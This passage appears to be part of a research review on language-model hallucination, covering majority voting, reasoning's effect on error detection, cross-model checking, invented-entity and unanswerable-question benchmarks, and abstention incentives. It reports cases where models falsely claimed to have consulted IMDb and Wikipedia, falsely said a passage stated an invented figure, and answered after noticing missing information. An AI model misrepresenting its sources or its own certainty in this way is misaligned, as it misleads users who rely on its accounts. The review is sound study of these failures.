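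To measure how alike the wrong answers were, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for a problem are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a, and the sum is over the distinct wrong answers. If five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. If all five differ, it is 0. The index for a whole test is the average over problems with at least two wrong samples.

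| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of ten rises would be about one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights and are not fully independent. Several of the individual rises are also small enough to be due to chance.

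A more serious concern is that reasoning corrects the easier problems, so the index compares different sets of problems. The remaining problems may just be those with one tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few problems left. Althoubi also notes that reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers on the mathematics tests, but this is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer different answers anyway.

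The practical harm was small because reasoning also made the models more accurate. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of the samples were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. The spread of wrong answers can change the result of the vote only on these problems, since a right answer given by a majority of the samples always wins. Reasoning makes voting less useful on these problems, but it also makes them less common.

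The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi compared four models with reasoning and four without on MATH-500, and voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors in both groups. On problems that the models mostly got wrong but answered correctly at least once, voting gave the right answer 10% of the time with reasoning and 14% without. That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

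All five tests use mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether Althoubi's result holds for open factual recall. Recall could well differ, because a common slip in mathematics leads to the same wrong number each time, whereas nothing in a question about an obscure birthday favours a particular wrong date. When Zhao and colleagues took a vote among repeated samples from each of five reasoning models on SimpleQA, all five models gave wrong answers less often, so the samples must still have disagreed on many questions. They did not compare these votes with votes taken with reasoning switched off.

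### Fewer errors, but weaker warning signs

Written reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first tested how well the probability a model gives its answer separates right answers from wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7%. But the AUROC of the answer's probability, which measures this separation, fell from 0.86 to 0.77 because the model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

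Their main experiment combined three ways of prompting for reasoning, four models, four sets of tasks, two ways of grading and eight methods of detecting hallucinations, for a total of 768 set-ups. Reasoning reduced hallucinations in most cases, though not with every prompt and task. It also lowered the detection method's AUROC in 440 set-ups, or 57%. We would expect a fall in about half of them if reasoning had no effect on detection, so this is a modest tendency.

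One of their examples asks for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to reason, a model introduced a wrong answer with "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", though it had consulted neither site. Its confidence score rose from 0.2 to 1.0 under a method that asks the model how certain it is. As with the invented list of AAAI fellows, the model's own text became a reason to believe its answer. Resampling still gave some warning, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, came up in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

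Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that methods that compare samples hold up better than methods that ask the model to judge itself. EigenScore, which compares the model's internal activity across samples, got worse in 48 of 96 set-ups. The version of SelfCheckGPT with a small classifier got worse in 56, and the version that has a language model compare the samples got worse in 68, among the highest counts for any method. In Althoubi's experiment, agreement between samples also predicted correctness slightly less well when reasoning was on. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 on the four tests other than MATH-500.

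Reasoning can lower AUROC without making any error harder to detect. If it corrects the errors the model was unsure about, the confident ones remain, and those were always hard to detect. The Matthau example shows that reasoning can also strengthen a false impression, but the totals combine both effects.

Fewer errors can get through even when detection gets weaker. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and a detector catches 15 of them. If reasoning halves the errors to 10 and the detector now catches only 6, it misses 4 errors instead of 5. The danger is greater for someone who keeps the old threshold and assumes the detector works as well as before.

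Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident samples in a vote, using eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the plain one.

### Asking a second model

A second model may catch a mistake that the first model keeps repeating, if it does not share that mistake. Unlike running the first model more, this draws on a second set of stored facts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

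They used this to build a better detector. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity, and combined its score with that of the classifier for the first model:

score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two classifiers' estimates that the answer is wrong, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second. They chose λ using separate questions. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Larger second models helped most, but even one with three billion weights improved on the original classifier for a model with seven billion. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong for training, and access to the second model's internal activity, which companies rarely give for their strongest models.

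The results from Colombian law look much less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

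The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues measured how often the second model repeated the first model's error, and they included questions the second model got right, which lowered the figure. Manrique and colleagues considered only models that were wrong. Both figures could be true of the same two models. If the second model were wrong on 11% of the questions where the first made self-consistent errors, and chose the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, it would repeat about 9.6% of those errors.

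The question format also affects how often models agree on a wrong answer. Each legal question had only three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Open questions have many more possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which excludes errors it made in most samples but not all.

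The 15-model vote did worse than the best model partly because of shared errors, but also because it gave equal weight to much weaker models, the worst of which got 57.7% right. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence of what the models know.

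Newer models also fail on many of the same items. *FinGREAT* (2026) tests how well models classify passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If the failures were independent, we would expect only two or three in common. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, though, and some of the passages may be ambiguous.

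*When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a comparison in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered reworded versions of financial questions. They got about nine in ten right, but 60% of their errors stayed largely the same across the rewordings. The two models shared these persistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, even when different companies trained the models.

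When models disagree, there has to be a way to choose between their answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied this with three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems. They took the majority answer from 16 samples of one model and replaced it if enough of a second model's eight samples agreed on a different answer.

A more accurate second model corrected about nine errors per 100 cases when at least five of eight samples had to agree, but only about one per 200 when all eight did. At the lower thresholds, a less accurate second model introduced more errors than it corrected. No combination was clearly better than using the more accurate model alone. When the weakest model supplied the original vote, the combined system did worse than a simple vote over the stronger model's eight samples, despite using three times as many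 samples.

Ma and Zhang also drew eight more reasoning samples from the original model, but these rarely overturned its vote, and never did when at least seven had to agree. Picking a different answer from the original 16 samples could not have fixed most of the errors either, because the right answer was among them for only 43% of the wrong votes. Running programs that the model wrote to solve the problem worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree on a new answer, this method corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. That makes sense in mathematics, where a program can do arithmetic that the model gets wrong.

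## Questions that have no answer

A second model or a program can correct a wrong answer only if a right one exists. Suppose someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? If the run started at 1, it was 7. If it went from 27 to 44, it was 37. The problem doesn't give the starting point, so it has no single answer, and the right response is to point that out. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) made this problem for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by having a model delete the starting number from a competition question. One of the models they trained to reason assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

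Other questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or ask about something that doesn't exist. All of these differ from a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that a particular model may not know. A better-informed model or a search engine could supply that date, but nothing could supply the erased number.

Questions with no answer make a cleaner test of hallucination. A guess at a birthday is occasionally right, and a model that abstains may have stored the date but failed to recall it. When no answer exists, neither can happen, so researchers don't need to find out what the model has stored. The two measures called "hallucination rate" also agree, because the second excludes correct answers and here there are none.

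Reasoning could find the gap in the blackboard problem, because everything needed to spot it is in the prompt. But a model asked about an invented medical term can rely only on its memory, and a nonexistent term looks much like a real one it never learned.

### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined pieces of real terms and names to create invented ones for testing models at scale. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events and works, they combined a common opening, such as "Methods in", with a rarer phrase from the same category to get names like "Methods in Intelligent Human".

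Some combinations turn out to be real, so the researchers searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there even once. Thinning out overused patterns left 62,411 invented combinations. A web search on a sample of 2,260 flagged 4.6% as real, but removing those barely changed the results.

Jung and Gonen asked each model whether the thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or happened. A second model judged whether each reply abstained, counting a reply that the thing didn't exist as an abstention. Across six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it was. Asking what something is presupposes that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. When asked where the "Delta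 Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the crash a second name.

The table shows results for some of these models and several others on a smaller set of about 2,300 inventions.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
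| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 4% | 58% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on most kinds of question, and Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the terms, about twice the rate of the 8B model.

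Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more on these questions, but their comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model accepted invented meanings more often than most of the others, but they come from different families, and the worst model in the table, Gemma 3 12B, has no thinking mode.

A better comparison is between gpt-oss-20b at low and medium reasoning effort. Its rate of invention was lower at medium effort for every kind of question, so more thinking did not seem to make it invent more. But these rates leave out runs that reached the token limit before giving an answer. At medium effort, such runs made up 20% of those about the meaning of terms and 75% of those about where a term came from. If every unfinished run about meaning had ended in an invention, the rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below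 the 55% at low effort. For every other kind of question, the same assumption would make the rate higher at medium effort than at low effort. At high effort, so few runs finished that the researchers gave no rates.

A low hallucination rate can also come from a general habit of abstaining. The three open models that did best on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. A user would find such a model safe but sometimes unhelpful. Models treated rare real concepts much as they treated invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, the correlation between abstention rates on invented and rare concepts was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common concepts. This would make sense if a model can only tell whether a term is familiar. It also suggests that models that make up details about invented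 concepts would do the same for obscure diseases or legal doctrines.

A reply that abstains can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found errors about related things in 11 of them, for instance when a model said it knew of no such event and then offered a similar one.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

*PhantomBench* compares models that differ in many ways, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers built them from. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some leave out information, like a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, don't make clear what the person wants, or have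 no agreed answer. One group concerns events after the model's training, so those questions have answers, but the model lacks them.

One study compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B with their non-reasoning counterparts, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. It measured how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions, counting "I don't know", an expression of uncertainty or a request for clarification as an abstention. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects for which developers mainly train reasoning. The study covered only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models learned from worked examples, so the figure may not apply to models trained by other methods.

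Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but on unanswerable school mathematics problems its abstention rate stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but the results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

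*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of pairs, made up of reasoning and chat versions from six model families. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. The chat models were better at abstaining, although that result came from four of the six pairs.

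These comparisons don't show which part of the training reduces abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Imitating good examples and learning from people's preferences mostly improved abstention, although imitating examples sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention overall. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider it unsettled whether models that get a full course of reasoning training hallucinate more in general.

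### Why rewarding right answers discourages abstention

Reinforcement learning of this kind gives one point to attempts with the right final answer and zero to everything else, so "I don't know" always scores zero. Training makes abstaining less likely on problems the model sometimes solves, because abstentions score lower than correct answers. If the model never solves a problem, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so training doesn't reward it there either. When every training problem has an answer, training includes no case where abstaining is the better choice.

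Song and colleagues trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. After training, all four refused almost no unanswerable mathematics problems (0–2% for three of them). They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable. On those, only "I don't know" earned a point.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
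|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The figures are refusal rates on questions with no answer, including factual ones such as "where are all aliens located?" This training used only mathematics, so the transfer to factual questions is striking. However, all five tests with answerable questions were also in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a mathematics problem would also have refused close to 100% of the unanswerable factual questions.

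Accuracy on the answerable mathematics tests changed by between +2 and −10 points. Some loss is to be expected because the reward gives the model equal credit for refusing a flawed problem and for solving a sound one. If the model would solve a problem 10% of the time when it is sound, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 9%.

Benchmarks reward guessing in the same way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rating scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a flawed answer. A developer who wants to score well on these benchmarks has a reason to train a model that always answers.

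They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only if p is greater than t.

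| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | above 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | above 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | above 90% |

(The paper prints the cost for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

On the blackboard problem, p must account for the chance that the problem includes all the information needed to solve it. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 60%, and its chance of solving a complete version at 80%. Its chance of being right is then 48%, so it should answer under ordinary grading but abstain if the threshold is 0.5.

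Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt because the model otherwise has no information about how cautious to be. A fair test would vary the threshold and check that the model answers less often, and more accurately, as the threshold rises. Their proposal changes the incentive but doesn't give the model the ability to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

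In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) illustrate the difficulty in an experiment with small models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Rewarding abstentions this way is equivalent to penalizing errors with scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), because adding t/(1 − t) to each of those scores and multiplying by 1 − t gives 1, t and 0. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the turning point, above which abstaining scores better on average, should be t = 0.7.

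When the reward for abstaining was lower than that, no training run ended with the model giving up on most problems. When it was sufficiently higher, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of new problems. Yet a model that is right 70% of the time surely gets many of those problems right almost every time, and it should have kept answering them at any of the thresholds in the table. The training seems to have changed how readily the model abstains in general instead of teaching it to recognize the problems it is likely to get wrong. A plausible reason, based on Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics, is that each update on one problem also changes the model's tendency to abstain on similar ones. Larger models may be better at distinguishing the problems they can solve from those they can't.

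### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs that models do notice, since the reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. Some of that doubt may be routine, though, because s1.1's developers trained it to write "Wait" and question itself. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also seemed to abstain more often on questions they should have answered.

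*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights on Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems. The prompt instructed the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. In some replies, the models invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about buying an appliance. In others, they kept going until they ran out of tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 17% of the replies were correct abstentions, 28% were invented answers and 55% never reached an answer. A count of false answers would leave out that 55%, but those replies are no more useful to the person asking than false answers are.

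The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had never finished, the model said "I don't know" at least once. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models also usually gave the right reason. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wording of the question reveals that something is wrong, and a person who had missed the gap might also find it after such a hint.

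Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity whether a problem was answerable. It became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. So the activity contains at least some information about answerability. But this activity is recorded while the model is writing, when the text may already say that a value is missing. The classifier may also pick up traces of o3-mini's rewording. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models internally detected that a problem was unanswerable and then failed to act on it.

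The classifier is useful regardless of what it detects. Liu and colleagues ran it after each segment of reasoning. When it indicated a missing condition, their program inserted a warning that the question might lack information and told the model to stop and say "I don't know" if the question depended on anything unstated. The program also prompted the model to finish early.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | With the warning | Right on answerable problems | With the warning |
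|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The warning mattered more than stopping early. When the program made R1-Distill-Llama-8B stop early without the warning, abstentions rose to 26%, but invented answers also rose, from 28% to 33%. Stopping early prevents endless reasoning, but it doesn't indicate to the model that the question may have no answer.

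Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the reasoning models they tested identified missing information within at most about the first quarter of their text, yet wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. People in a small comparison experiment took about the same time on both kinds. The researchers trained four models with a reward that counts the final response and penalises reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether it has enough information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The models still answered answerable questions about as well as before. Much of their extra reasoning had apparently gone into working around gaps they had already identified.

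### When the prompt supplies something to use

A user can also supply the missing information in the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school mathematics problems and added a question with an unsupported premise. One problem involves 14 items but does not mention money. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that the problem had no financial information. When the premise was changed to "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

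Neither premise is in the original problem, and only the price is useful in a calculation. The table shows how often four models pointed out that the question was unanswerable and how often they gave an answer, though a single reply can do both.

| Model | Pointed out the gap, useless premise | Pointed out the gap, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
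| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

It would be unfair to call all of these answers hallucinations. If someone says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", working out $42 is a normal and helpful reply, and the models had no instruction to reject new premises. Madiraju accepts this and concludes only that the models check for support mainly when they have nothing to calculate with. Whether they check matters more when the premise comes from a faulty search result or another program, because nobody has asked the model to suppose it.

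In a version that supplied short encyclopedia passages, models sometimes went beyond supposing the invented figure and falsely wrote that the passage stated it.

Madiraju also removed or changed values in Gemma-4-E2B's own reasoning, though the correct values could still be worked out from the problem. The model recalculated missing values but usually accepted wrong ones. When a value late in a worked solution was missing, the model still reached the right answer 98% of the time, compared with only 35% when the value was wrong. Across all the altered solutions, it pointed out the wrong value in only 34% of cases.

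Contradictions have a similar effect. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models US tax cases and asked for the tax due, or "null" if the facts did not determine it. They removed a necessary number, such as a person's income, from some cases and added a sentence that conflicted with the facts to others. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that Alice owed $6,621 when she and Bob filed separately. With her income removed, it returned null. When the case said both that the couple filed jointly and that they filed separately, it answered $6,621 again.

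When a number was missing, the four models that did well on ordinary cases almost never gave the original answer, but they didn't always abstain. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained on only 27% of those cases and often answered $0. When an added sentence contradicted the case, all four usually ignored it. The researchers then gave the same model the same case and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

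| Model | Abstained when solving | Gave the original answer | Reported the contradiction when checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 76% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 68% | 83% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 15% | 63% | 75% |

A simple way to use this is to run the check as a separate call and abstain if it flags a contradiction. Across all six models, this rule raised abstention on contradictory cases to 71–83% and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most about five points. It required no retraining, and the checking model had the same weights as the one that had missed the problem.

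The check detects contradictions well but does poorly at almost everything else. It reported missing facts in 80% of ordinary cases, because a strict reader can always ask for more, such as a taxpayer's age. The rule works only because it ignores those reports. It caught nearly all conflicts over joint and separate filing but only 30–59% of those over the number of dependents. Some of the conflicts over dependents aren't strict contradictions, since a person can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent.

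Telling a model to check the question doesn't always help, either. Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test used one prompt on one small model, which had to judge the question and answer it in the same reply. Sadowski and Chudziak separated these two steps, which may partly explain why their check worked.

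Solving the case again was a much weaker safeguard. Sadowski and Chudziak compared three runs of each of the four stronger models and treated any disagreement as a warning, but this caught only 11–35% of the contradictions. More varied samples might have caught more, because most of the models ran at temperature zero, where runs have little chance to differ.
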